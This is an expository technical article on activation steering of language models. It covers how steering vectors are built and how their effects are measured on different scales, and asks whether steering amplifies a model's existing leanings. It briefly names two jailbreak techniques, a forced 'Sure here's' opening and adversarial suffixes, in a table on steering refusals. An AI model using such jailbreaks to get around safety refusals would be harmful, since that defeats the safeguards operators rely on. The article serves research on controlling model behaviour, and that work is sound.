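# When steering a language model strengthens what it was already inclined to do

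## What steering is and what it means to amplify a tendency

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Steering changes a model's behaviour while it is in use, without retraining it. An operator might steer a chatbot to flatter its users less, or to refuse dangerous requests more often. Some experiments suggest that the effect of steering depends on what the model was already inclined to do. Steering toward a behaviour would then have the most effect where the model already leaned toward it, and might strengthen the unwanted answer where the model leaned the other way. This differs from the simplest picture of steering, in which every answer moves the same distance in the intended direction. The research literature has no settled name for this dependence on existing tendencies.

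### From a prompt to probabilities

A model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, each vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them, so the vectors at any depth are the original ones plus the results of all earlier layers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this running total the residual stream and describe it as the channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. The numbers in it are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

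After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: writing z(i) for the logit of token i,

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model picks a next token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If one divides the probability of one token by that of another, the sum cancels. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and most of the measurements below rest on this fact.

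Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, sort the ways of controlling a model by where they intervene: the weights, the prompt, the decoding step or the activations. Further training changes the weights, so it is not steering. Steering through the prompt means adding text, such as an instruction or examples, and running the model as usual on the longer input. Steering at the decoding step leaves the internal computation alone and adjusts the scores or probabilities just before the model picks a token. For instance, adding c to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds relative to all the others by exp(c), whatever the prompt.

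Steering through activations is less predictable. The operator changes the residual stream partway through the network, most commonly by addition, and the remaining layers process the change together with everything else the prompt put there. The same change may therefore affect the logits differently after different prompts.

### Contrastive activation addition

Turner and colleagues built each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. For one vector, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, scaled the difference and added it to the model's activations while it processed other text. They made a wedding vector the same way, from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, and had GPT-2-XL complete the opening "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times. With the vector added at the best layer, over 90% of the completions contained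 a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without it.

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts includes all the incidental differences between them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Most experiments on steering and existing tendencies use this method, described next, or a close relative.

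1. Collect questions with two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour of interest. A question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. "Yes" shows the behaviour and "No" shows its opposite.
2. Write out each question twice, once with the letter of the matching answer at the end and once with the letter of the opposite answer. The two texts differ in a single token.
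3. Run the model on both texts, record the activations at the position of the letter in one chosen layer, and subtract.
4. Average the differences over all N questions. With x for a question, y₊ for the matching answer, y₋ for the opposite one and a(·) for the recorded activations, the steering vector is

v = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)].

5. During use, replace the activations h at that layer with h + λv. The number λ is the multiplier. A positive multiplier steers toward the behaviour, a negative one away from it, and zero leaves the model as it was.

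Subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair share, and averaging removes much of what is peculiar to one question. But if (A) were always the matching answer, the vector would partly encode the letter A, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised which letter stood for the behaviour in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They also added the vector only at the last token position, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added it at every position after the user's prompt, including each new token of a reply.

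Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, a conversational model from Meta. On 50 held-out corrigibility questions, the larger model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of 1 and 0.45 with a multiplier of −1. Steering hardly changed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering and fell slightly with both multipliers, to 0.60 and 0.56. Large multipliers made free-form text worse, so the researchers used a modest range.

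### Propensity, predisposition and steerability

The propensity of a model toward a behaviour on a given prompt is how strongly it favours that behaviour there. For two-answer questions, Tan and colleagues define it as a difference of logits:

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋).

A difference of logits is the log of a ratio of probabilities, so m is also the log-odds of the matching answer when the choice is between the two answers. The probability of the matching answer is then 1/(1 + exp(−m)). At m = 0 the model is evenly split, and a positive m means it prefers the matching answer, or gives it more probability. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to longer answers in *Why Steering Works*. They take two whole completions of a prompt, one showing a concept and one showing its opposite, and subtract the log-probability of the second from that of the first.

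Predisposition, or m₀, is a model's propensity on a particular prompt before any steering. Calling a model sycophantic summarises its behaviour over many prompts, and on some of them it may lean firmly the other way. An average probability of 0.5 over 50 questions could mean that the model is evenly split on every question, or that it leans strongly one way on 25 of them and strongly the other way on the rest. Predisposition also depends on the surrounding text, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation). Panickssery and colleagues measured how often the larger Llama 2 model chose "myopic" rewards, which are smaller but come sooner. With the same weights and questions, the average probability was 0.49 with no system prompt, 0.81 with one that asked for the behaviour and 0.43 with one that asked for its opposite.

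Steerability measures how much the propensity changes per unit of steering. Tan and colleagues computed the propensity at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, drew the best-fitting straight line through the seven points and took its slope. Since these multipliers are symmetric around zero, the least-squares formula reduces to

s = Σ λ·m(λ) / Σ λ².

A slope of 2 means that each unit of the multiplier adds about 2 to the log-odds. On some prompts the slope is negative, so increasing the multiplier lowers the log-odds, the opposite of the intended effect. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler measure of the effect on a prompt, which is the steered propensity at one fixed multiplier minus the unsteered propensity. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) still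 uses the same definitions of propensity and slope, applying them across six models and 38 datasets.

Researchers often report steerability for a whole dataset, using the mean propensity over all its questions. That average can't show whether steering amplifies existing tendencies. If half the questions have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1, the overall slope is 0.5, which looks like the effect of a weak but consistent vector.

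### The weak form, the strong form and the uniform shift

If steering amplified nothing, it would change the log-odds by the same amount whatever the model's predisposition, so that m(λ) = m₀ + aλ with the same a for every prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives this pattern from a theory in which steering changes how probable a concept is for the model before it takes the prompt into account. Examples in the prompt add another term to the log-odds. Across five sets of persona questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on data left out of the fitting. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the theory only within the range of multipliers where the effect kept rising, and they fitted it to averages, so the result doesn't show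 whether individual questions shifted by the same amount.

Amplification could take a weak or a strong form, both different from a uniform shift. In the weak form, steering toward a behaviour moves the model more on prompts where it already leans that way. Steering may still help on every prompt, but it helps least where it is most needed. In the strong form, the same steering favours whichever answer the model already preferred, even the unwanted one, so it makes the intended behaviour less likely on some prompts.

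The formula m(λ) = m₀ + λ(a + k·m₀) illustrates how the weak and strong forms are related. With k = 0, it gives the uniform shift. With a = 1 and k = 0.5, a multiplier of 1 raises the log-odds by 2 on a prompt that starts at 2, by 1 on a prompt that starts at 0 and by 0.5 on a prompt that starts at −1, which is the weak form. On a prompt that starts at −3, the same multiplier lowers the log-odds by 0.5. With a = 0, steering multiplies the starting log-odds by the same factor on every prompt, so the strong form holds on all of them. Real models need not follow this formula, but it shows that evidence for the weak form is not yet evidence for the strong one.

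*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) illustrates the strong form with an experiment on the small model Gemma-3-4B. The model was steered on two question sets with the same vector, built to favour correct answers. The vector had a larger effect on the answer the model already preferred, whether that answer was correct, in agreement with the steering, or incorrect, in conflict with it.

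### Why the choice of scale matters

Both forms of the claim compare the size of an effect across prompts, and the comparison depends on the units used to measure the effect. For example, a uniform shift might add exactly 1 to the log-odds on three prompts where the behaviour starts out unlikely, as likely as not, and likely.

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of after to before | Cut in the probability of the opposite answer |
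|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 13 | 2.3 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 23 | 1.5 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 6 | 1.07 | 61% |

The push is the same size in each row on the log-odds scale, but its effect seems largest on the undecided prompt when measured in percentage points, and largest where the behaviour was rare when measured as a ratio. Someone who measured the share of opposite answers that disappear would conclude that steering is strongest where the model already agreed, and would mistakenly report the weak form in data that contain no amplification in log-odds. A study that used percentage points could reach the same wrong conclusion if all its prompts started below 0.50, since the gains rise with the starting probability over most of that range.

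Changes in probability can also hide real amplification, because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose steering pushed twice as hard on the third prompt and added 2 to its log-odds. The probability would rise from 0.90 to about 0.985, a gain of 8.5 points, which is still less than the 13 points on the first prompt.

In published results too, the choice of scale can change which effect looks larger. In the myopic-reward test, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the behaviour from 0.49 to 0.66 without a system prompt, and from 0.81 to 0.94 with a system prompt that encouraged it. The gain where the behaviour was already likely was smaller in percentage points (13 against 17) but larger in log-odds (about 1.3 against 0.7). The log-odds figures are rough, because the log-odds of an average is not the average of the log-odds. For corrigibility, the gain in log-odds was about 1.3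 in both conditions, so the myopic-reward figures don't prove that steering generally amplifies existing tendencies.

Medical statisticians have long called this problem effect modification. The second part of *Methods in causal inference* gives an example in which treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. Both groups gain 5, but the outcome doubles in the first and grows by only a third in the second. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when the treatment and the grouping variable both influence the outcome, the effect must differ between groups on at least one of two scales, additive or multiplicative. Steering and predisposition both influence the answer, so "the effect depends on predisposition" is nearly uninformative unless the scale is specified. Trials that combine two treatments can also use odds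 ratios, as in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, and no interaction on that scale corresponds to the uniform shift.

Log-odds are the sensible scale for the weak form because a uniform shift is flat on that scale, so any slope needs an explanation. Tan and colleagues add that logit differences are likely to be closer to linear in the activations than probabilities are. However, Xu and colleagues found that log-odds rise roughly linearly only for small multipliers and then flatten out, so a fair comparison between prompts has to stay within the linear range.

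This problem affects the strong form much less. An *Annual Research Review* on developmental disorders notes that the direction of an interaction can change with the scale, except when a factor raises the risk in one group and lowers it in another. Converting log-odds to probabilities can change the size of an effect but not its direction. So if steering raises the probability of the wanted answer relative to the alternative on some prompts and lowers it on others, the reversal will appear on both scales.

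Expected prompts are those that a deployed system is likely to receive and that its operator knows well enough in advance to sample and test. The question of amplification arises for these prompts because the operator can measure the model's predisposition on each one before steering, and so may be able to find out where steering would strengthen an unwanted tendency.

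## Why some ways of steering would amplify an existing lean

Whether steering amplifies a tendency depends first on how the edit changes the activations. Most steering adds the same vector to every activation, so any amplification has to arise later in the network. Other edits amplify by design, pushing each activation further in the direction it already pointed.

### Four operations on an activation

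Take a steering vector u of length 1 and an activation vector h at some layer. The dot product c = h·u, the component of h along u, measures how far the activation already points in the steering direction. Suppose one prompt starts at c = +0.5 and another at c = −0.5.

The usual operation replaces h with h + u, which adds 1 to both components. Turner and colleagues compare such vectors to "virtual bias terms", since a bias in a neural network is a constant that a layer adds to every input. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, an early and wide-ranging paper on reading and controlling activations, list addition alongside two other operations. One of them adds the vector with the sign of the existing component:

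h′ = h + sign(h·u)u.

They use it for "conditional effects", to amplify activity along the chosen direction. The other operation, projection, removes the component along that direction: h′ = h − (h·u)u. They don't list multiplying the component, which is the simplest way to amplify it. Doubling it, for example, gives h′ = h + (h·u)u.

| Operation | Prompt starting at +0.5 | Prompt starting at −0.5 | Gap between the prompts |
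|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Add 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Add 1 with the sign of the component | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Double the component | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Remove the component | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the sign-dependent step and doubling amplify a lean by construction. Both widen the gap between the prompts and push the second prompt further from where an operator steering toward u would want it. But the sign-dependent step changes weak leans far more. It turns components of 0.01 and −0.01 into 1.01 and −1.01, so two nearly identical prompts end up far apart, while doubling leaves them at 0.02 and −0.02. Removal erases leans in both directions, including the ones the operator wanted.

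Zou and colleagues chose the sign-dependent step because they wanted amplification. They had found a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and hoped to use it to make the model refuse harmful instructions. Adding the vector everywhere risked making the model treat every instruction as harmful. The sign-dependent step was supposed to make harmful instructions look more harmful and harmless ones less so. They tested both operations on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful, and repeated the test with two kinds of jailbreak, text that tricks a model into complying. Each cell below gives the share of harmless instructions that the model followed, then the share of harmful ones that it refused.

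| Steering | No jailbreak | Request to begin with "Sure here's" | Adversarial nonsense suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% / 99% | 98% / 65% | 98% / 16% |
| Addition | 86% / 99% | 95% / 78% | 92% / 81% |
| Sign-dependent step | 88% / 99% | 96% / 84% | 92% / 83% |

The sign-dependent step did at least as well as addition in every cell, but never beat it by more than six points. It also reduced helpfulness somewhat, which is odd because it should have pushed harmless instructions away from harmfulness. This may be because the sign changes where h·u is zero, and the model isn't necessarily undecided there. If activations have a large average component along u, most prompts share a sign and the operation turns into ordinary addition. Doubling has the same weakness. So both operations amplify the component along u by construction, but they amplify the model's actual lean only if the component's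 sign matches it.

### At the last layer, a constant push amplifies nothing

A uniform shift is exactly what happens when an operator adds a vector at the very end of the network. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, study this final step, where the model compares its last vector h with a fixed vector g(y) for each possible token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h·g(y)), so the log-odds between two tokens are

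log p(y)/p(y′) = h·(g(y) − g(y′)).

Replacing h with h + λv adds λv·(g(y) − g(y′)) to these log-odds. The added term doesn't contain h, so it can't depend on the prompt or on which token was ahead. Multiplying h by 2 instead would double every log-odds and so extend every lead.

Equal shifts in log-odds can produce large differences in what the model writes. Park and colleagues warn that differences between logits are not probabilities, because a token's probability also depends on all the other tokens. After "He is my", an ideal intervention from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged. Simply adding a steering vector often fails to do this. When they steered Gemma-3-4B toward third-person verbs after a phrase ending "to build and", much of the probability went to the unrelated token "to" at intermediate strengths. A test that compares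 only two answers would miss this, and could show the wanted answer gaining on the other while both became less likely.

Their remedy, dual steering, shows that whether a push is constant depends on the coordinates used to measure it. Dual steering adds the vector to the probability-weighted average of the token vectors g(y), rather than to h. In theory, this reaches a given level of the target concept with the least disturbance to everything else, provided that a linear readout captures the concept well. With only two possible tokens, equal steps in this average are equal steps in probability. A step of 5 percentage points adds 0.20 to the log-odds from 0.50, 0.75 from 0.90 and 0.46 from 0.10. Exact dual steering would therefore change the log-odds by unequal amounts without ever favouring the unwanted answer. Their experiments don't test this, because the practical algorithm takes steps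 of fixed length in the ordinary activation space and they compare methods at equal probabilities of the target concept.

### How a constant push could amplify further back

Operators usually add the vector in a middle layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers to future work. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give a useful way to write what comes out at the other end:

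logits(λ) = W·N(h + λv + R(λ)).

Here h is the activation at the steered layer, and W is the table of token vectors. The push λv travels unchanged along the residual stream to the end of the network. R(λ) is everything the later layers add, including any change the push causes in their output. N is a normalisation step that rescales the final vector to a standard length. Without N or any such change in R, steering would be a uniform shift, so amplification has to come from N or from the change in R.

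Normalisation by itself tends to dampen an existing lean. Suppose the later layers did not respond to the push, and let r be the length of the final vector before steering divided by its length afterwards. Ignoring the finer details of normalisation, the steered log-odds are r(m₀ + λa), where m₀ is the predisposition and a is the effect of the vector per unit of steering when r is 1. If steering lengthens the vector so that r = 0.8, and λ and a are both 1, a prompt that starts at 2 rises by 0.4 to 2.4, while a prompt that starts at −2 rises by 1.2 to −0.8. Steering then has three times the effect where the model leaned the other way. It could amplify the lean only if the push shortened the vector, making r greater than 1.

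The later layers offer more possibilities because they are nonlinear. If one responded to the cube of the component, a push from 0.5 to 1.5 would raise its response by 3.25, from 0.125 to 3.375, while the same size push from −0.5 to 0.5 would raise it by only 0.25. This difference is the weak form of the claim. But neither the cube nor any other increasing function of the component could produce the strong form, which requires the response to fall in some cases when the component is pushed up.

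To amplify an existing lean, steering has to interact with something else in the prompt, and one simple way is to multiply its effect. Suppose the log-odds of the correct answer are g × d, where d is the direction and strength of the evidence in the prompt and g is how strongly the model follows that evidence. An operator who intends to add "correctness" but instead raises g from 1 to 2 will move the log-odds from 0.85 to 1.7 on a question the model was getting right, and from −0.85 to −1.7 on one it was getting wrong. Transformers can multiply in this way because attention and many feed-forward layers multiply quantities computed from the same activations. Whether real steering vectors work this way is an empirical question, and later layers might just as well counteract the steering.

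### The answer-basin hypothesis

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* offers a reason to expect something like the product. A model can reach the same answer through many different texts, as when several chains of reasoning arrive at the same number. The paper groups all the continuations that give an answer into that answer's basin, and defines the answer's mass as their total probability:

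m(a) = Σ P(y), summed over all continuations y that yield the answer a.

On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the mass of an option is the probability of its letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the valid letters sum to 1. When there are two options, the propensity is the log of the ratio between their masses. In open-ended writing, researchers have to estimate mass by sampling many responses and deciding which ones count as the same answer.

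Researchers commonly look for a "correctness" direction by comparing a model's activations after correct answers with those after wrong ones. But models are often right, so correct answers also tend to have more mass, and the comparison mixes correctness with mass. The hypothesis is that the resulting direction mostly tracks mass. More exactly, the hypothesis is that there is a direction w, shared across questions, such that the average activation after the likelier of two answers always lies further along w than the average after the less likely one. The paper describes this as an idealisation and tests how closely models match it.

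In one test, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read an activation through a weighted sum, on pairs of wrong answers to predict which one the model gave a higher probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, these probes picked the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time across four models, against 25% by chance. A direction learned without any correct answers shouldn't do so well if it stood for correctness alone. Models may still have a separate representation of correctness, since a probe can succeed by using anything that accompanies it.

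In the paper, the activation at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer, also partly predicted how concentrated the masses would be. Given two questions, a linear probe identified the one with the more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So models contain information about how settled they are, as the product example requires, but the fact that a probe can read that information doesn't show that a steering vector changes it.

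The paper makes a further claim about steering, which it calls the transport hypothesis. Let G(a) be the log of the ratio of answer a's mass after steering to its mass before. By definition, the new log-odds between answers a and b are the old log-odds plus G(a) − G(b). The hypothesis is that when a started with more mass than b, a positive push along a mass-tracking direction makes G(a) larger than G(b), so the initially likelier answer gains more in relative terms, whether or not it is correct. On a two-answer question this is the strong form, since the wanted answer becomes more likely when the model already favored it (agreement) and less likely when the model favored the other answer (conflict).

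A sharpening rule, which is not the paper's formula, illustrates the pattern. If two answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, squaring them gives 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing by the sum gives about 0.84 and 0.16. The rule helps if the correct answer started at 0.7, but nearly halves that answer's probability if it started at 0.3. Squaring doubles the log-odds from 0.85 to 1.7, just as doubling g did in the earlier example. The transport hypothesis specifies which answer gains but not by how much, so it would also hold if steering added 0.1 to every lead, large or small.

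*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* assumes transport rather than deriving it. Its assumption about w does imply that a vector averaged over many differences between likelier and less likely answers points partly along w. But the remaining layers transform the steered activation nonlinearly, as the paper acknowledges, so the geometry doesn't guarantee that the likelier answer will gain. The evidence for the prediction is that the steering results on Gemma-3-4B agreed with it.

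Independent evidence also indicates that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous range of directions between the plain difference of class averages, which most steering uses, and a version adjusted to separate the classes as cleanly as possible. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best detecting and steering directions differed in all three models, and steering worked better closer to the plain difference. Good probe results for mass are therefore weak evidence about what the same direction will do when an operator adds it.

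### Steering only toward tokens the model finds plausible

Steering at the decoding step can also amplify an existing lean, even though it skips the later layers. A fixed bonus shifts every logit it is added to by the same amount, but methods that add a bonus often restrict which tokens can receive it, and that restriction depends on the model's existing preferences.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method. It scores every token by how much more often the token occurs in text with the wanted style, such as polite or easy-to-read text, than in other text. At each step, the method takes the model's K most likely next tokens, picks the few with the highest style scores, and adds a fixed bonus δ to their logits. Restricting the bonus to likely tokens keeps the text fluent, because a token that makes no sense in context never gets it.

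In one of their tests the best bonus was δ = 1.5, which multiplies a token's odds against unboosted tokens by about 4.5. Suppose an operator wants to boost both "please", which has a probability of 0.10, and "kindly", which has a probability of 0.001, but only "please" is likely enough to be among the K candidates and receive the bonus. The probability of "please" rises to about 0.33. The logit of "kindly" stays the same, but its probability drops to about 0.0007 because "please" has taken a larger share.

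This amplification has a threshold. Tokens outside the candidate set get no push, and every boosted token inside it gets the same push, however likely it was. Which tokens get boosted also depends on the model's starting point, because the rule picks the highest-scoring candidates whatever their actual scores. If none of the candidates is polite, the bonus goes to the least impolite ones.

On average the method worked well. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a GPT-4o judge found that 84.5% of the steered texts matched the requested reading level, compared with 37.1% when An and colleagues put the request in the prompt. Steering produced toxic text in only 38% of the cases that called for it, although prompting did so in just 0.5%. A threshold would cause a shortfall like this whenever toxic words fell outside the candidate set. But we can't tell from averages over a whole test whether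 that was the cause or whether, for example, the bonus was too small.

### How the effect changes with strength

All these accounts also depend on how strongly the operator steers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out the effect of steering strength in a deliberately simple setting. Every token belongs to exactly one concept, every context contains tokens from a single concept, and the language model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The operator adds a steering vector just before the output. This vector is the average activation for contexts with the target concept minus the average for contexts without it.

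Each token z then has a score M(z), which is the average log-probability of the token in the contexts that have the concept minus its average in those that don't. It follows from their assumptions that steering multiplies the token's probability by exp(λM(z)) and then rescales everything to sum to 1. The log-odds between any two tokens change in a straight line, so this theory contains no amplification at all. Yet the probabilities behave in ways that an observer could easily take for it. For example, suppose the vector is for joy and the model is choosing among three words:

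| Token | Score M | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "joyful" | 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| "happy" | 1 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| "table" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, even though its log-odds against "table" increase by exactly 1 with each unit of steering. A token gains probability only while its score is above the average score of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and "joyful" eventually raises that average above the score of "happy". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall in this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it. Where the peak falls depends on the context, so the same strong multiplier may leave a token's probability still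 rising for one prompt and already falling for another.

The theory predicts that the probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, with each context starting at a different point on the curve. Gains in percentage points therefore differ between prompts even without amplification. To test this on real models, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, and the exceptions came from strengths at which the model's output drifted into punctuation.

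In the simple model, steering also increases the language model's average error in predicting ordinary text. For multipliers near zero, this increase grows with the square of the multiplier, so doubling a small multiplier roughly quadruples the added error. An operator therefore can't keep raising the multiplier to overcome a strong unwanted lean without making the language model worse at everything else.

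At very large strengths, the full transformer behaves differently from the simple model. If the operator steers every position in the prompt, λv eventually dominates the rest of the vector, and normalisation leaves only the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that no longer depend on the prompt. It follows, though they don't say so, that steering at extreme strength must erase existing leans instead of strengthening them. For example, if the limiting log-odds of the wanted answer are 3, a prompt that started at −3 gains 6, and one that started at 5 loses 2. Amplification by a constant push can therefore occur only over a limited range of strengths, and experiments on the same model could support opposite conclusions if they used different multipliers.

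### Predictions that separate the accounts

The accounts differ most clearly on questions where the model prefers the unwanted answer. The table shows how much the log-odds of the wanted answer change when an operator steers toward it. The steering strength is moderate unless the last column indicates a different strength.

| Account | Model already prefers the wanted answer | Model prefers the unwanted answer | As strength increases |
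|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | Rises | Rises by the same amount | All prompts move in parallel |
| Cube-like response in a later layer | Rises a lot | Rises less, at least for mild leans | The gap between these prompts widens |
| Sharpening, or commitment times evidence | Rises | Falls | Prompts spread out from an even split |
| Bonus for plausible tokens only | Rises | Rises if the token is among the candidates, otherwise no gain | The threshold stays where it was |
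| Normalisation that lengthens the vector | Rises less, and may fall | Rises more | All prompts approach the same value |

The most informative test is therefore to keep the vector fixed and sort questions by the answer the model initially prefers. A fall in the conflict group would rule out a uniform shift and any purely increasing response. It wouldn't be enough to identify sharpening, because a fixed push toward whichever answer leads would also produce a fall. To distinguish those two, a researcher would have to plot the change against the size of the initial lead. Under sharpening, larger leads would grow by more, whereas under a fixed push the plot would be flat except for a jump at the even split.

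Another test is to reverse the sign of the multiplier. If steering shifts all questions uniformly, steering away from correctness should make the correct answer less likely on every question. Under a sharpening rule, it should flatten the probabilities, which would make the correct answer more likely where the model was wrong. For example, taking square roots instead of squares turns 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.60 and 0.40. The transport hypothesis covers only positive multipliers, so if the probabilities did not flatten, that would count against sharpening without refuting the hypothesis. A more direct test of the hypothesis would use a vector that averages the differences between pairs of wrong answers, each difference pointing toward the more likely answer. If mass explains the effect of steering vectors, this vector should shift answers much as a "correctness" vector of the same length does.

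Some large differences between prompts fit both accounts. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions that the models had got wrong. The rate of declining to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model had given varying wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept repeating the same one. The weak form could explain this gap, since a model whose answers vary is presumably closer to declining, but so could a uniform shift. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds of declining on every question, it changes the model's preferred response only where those log-odds were between −2 and 0, which was probably true of more of the questions with varying answers. Telling the accounts apart would require the log-odds of declining before and after steering.

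Theory can't predict which of these patterns a given model will show. The shift is exactly uniform at the last layer, and dependence on the prompt disappears entirely at infinite strength. But operators steer at earlier layers and with finite strength, so the outcome depends on how the later layers respond. Several mechanisms may also operate at once. If normalisation shrinks existing leans while a later layer amplifies them, the two effects could roughly cancel at one multiplier, making steering look uniform, but not at the next.

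## Experiments that sort questions by the answer the model already prefers

Two studies measured the effect of steering separately on questions where the model already preferred the wanted answer, with opposite results. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu and colleagues found that steering favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, which is the strong form of the claim. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) found that steering helped on average but made the wanted answer less likely where the model already preferred it. Neither result fits the uniform shift described by Bigelow and colleagues.

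### One vector, two groups of questions

Yu and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B-PT, a small Google base model, meaning one trained to continue text but not further trained to hold conversations. They used multiple-choice questions from BBQ, whose options include social stereotypes, and SafetyBench, whose options include unsafe behaviour. They measured the model's initial preference by presenting the options in different orders and averaging the logits of the letters that stood for each option. They classed a question as in agreement if the correct answer had a higher average logit than the wrong one, and as in conflict if it had a lower one.

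They built one vector for each set. They wrote each question followed by the text of one option, recorded the activation at the option's last token, and averaged the differences between the activations for correct and wrong options. For this they used 100 questions from BBQ and 300 from SafetyBench, all in agreement. During testing they added the vector after layer 19 for BBQ and layer 16 for SafetyBench, at the end of the prefix "Answer:" and at every later position from which the model predicts a token of the answer. They varied the multiplier from 0 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01.

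The test covered 100 agreement and 100 conflict questions from BBQ, and 300 of each from SafetyBench. For each answer option, the researchers measured how much steering changed the average log-probability of its tokens. On both datasets, the correct answer gained more on agreement questions, and the wrong answer gained more on conflict questions. The researchers plotted these changes with 95% intervals, computed by resampling groups of related questions 2,000 times. They give no numerical values, so the direction of the effect is much easier to establish than its size.

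If the result holds, it rules out a uniform shift in this model. It doesn't show whether larger leads grow by more, because Yu and colleagues pooled large and small leads in each group. They didn't try negative multipliers. They also describe no comparison with a random vector of the same length, so many kinds of disturbance at these layers could possibly help the leading answer.

Averaging log-probability over tokens can also misrepresent how steering changes the odds between answers. Suppose steering adds an average of 0.3 per token to a two-token answer and 0.2 per token to a six-token answer. The short answer gains more on the researchers' measure, but the long one gains more in total log-probability (1.2 against 0.6), so the odds move in its favour. Answer letters avoid this problem because each is a single token. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues applied the same vectors to the same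 questions and recorded how the logit of each answer letter changed, averaged over all orders of the options. They present these changes only as a plot, without stating a conclusion, so their argument rests mainly on the results for the option texts.

The experiment covers one model with 4 billion parameters, and most of the answers are no longer than a sentence. It appeared as a preprint in September 2026, and no other group is known to have repeated the experiment.

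### Vectors built from questions the model gets wrong

In the same study, Yu and colleagues also built two vectors for each combination of three question sets and two models, one from 80 agreement questions and the other from 80 conflict questions. Both times, they subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as one would expect if the activations mostly track how probable an answer is. In conflict questions the correct answer is the less probable one, so this subtraction gives a vector that points toward lower probability.

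However, "nearly opposite" describes a two-dimensional plot of the vectors. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and plotted the vectors along the top two. The activations have thousands of dimensions, so two vectors could look opposite in the plot and still share a component outside those two dimensions, which might be the part that represents correctness. The angle between the full vectors would show how close to opposite they are, but the paper doesn't report it.

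Their probe results suggest that the reversal is sometimes only partial. They trained one correctness probe on agreement questions and another on conflict questions, then used each to pick the best of 128 sampled solutions to school maths problems. The agreement probe picked a correct solution for 78.7% of the 188 test problems, and the conflict probe for 70.7%. A fully reversed direction should have done far worse. The damage was greater on multiple-choice questions. In all twelve combinations of model and question set, the conflict probe did worse than choosing the option with the highest average log-probability.

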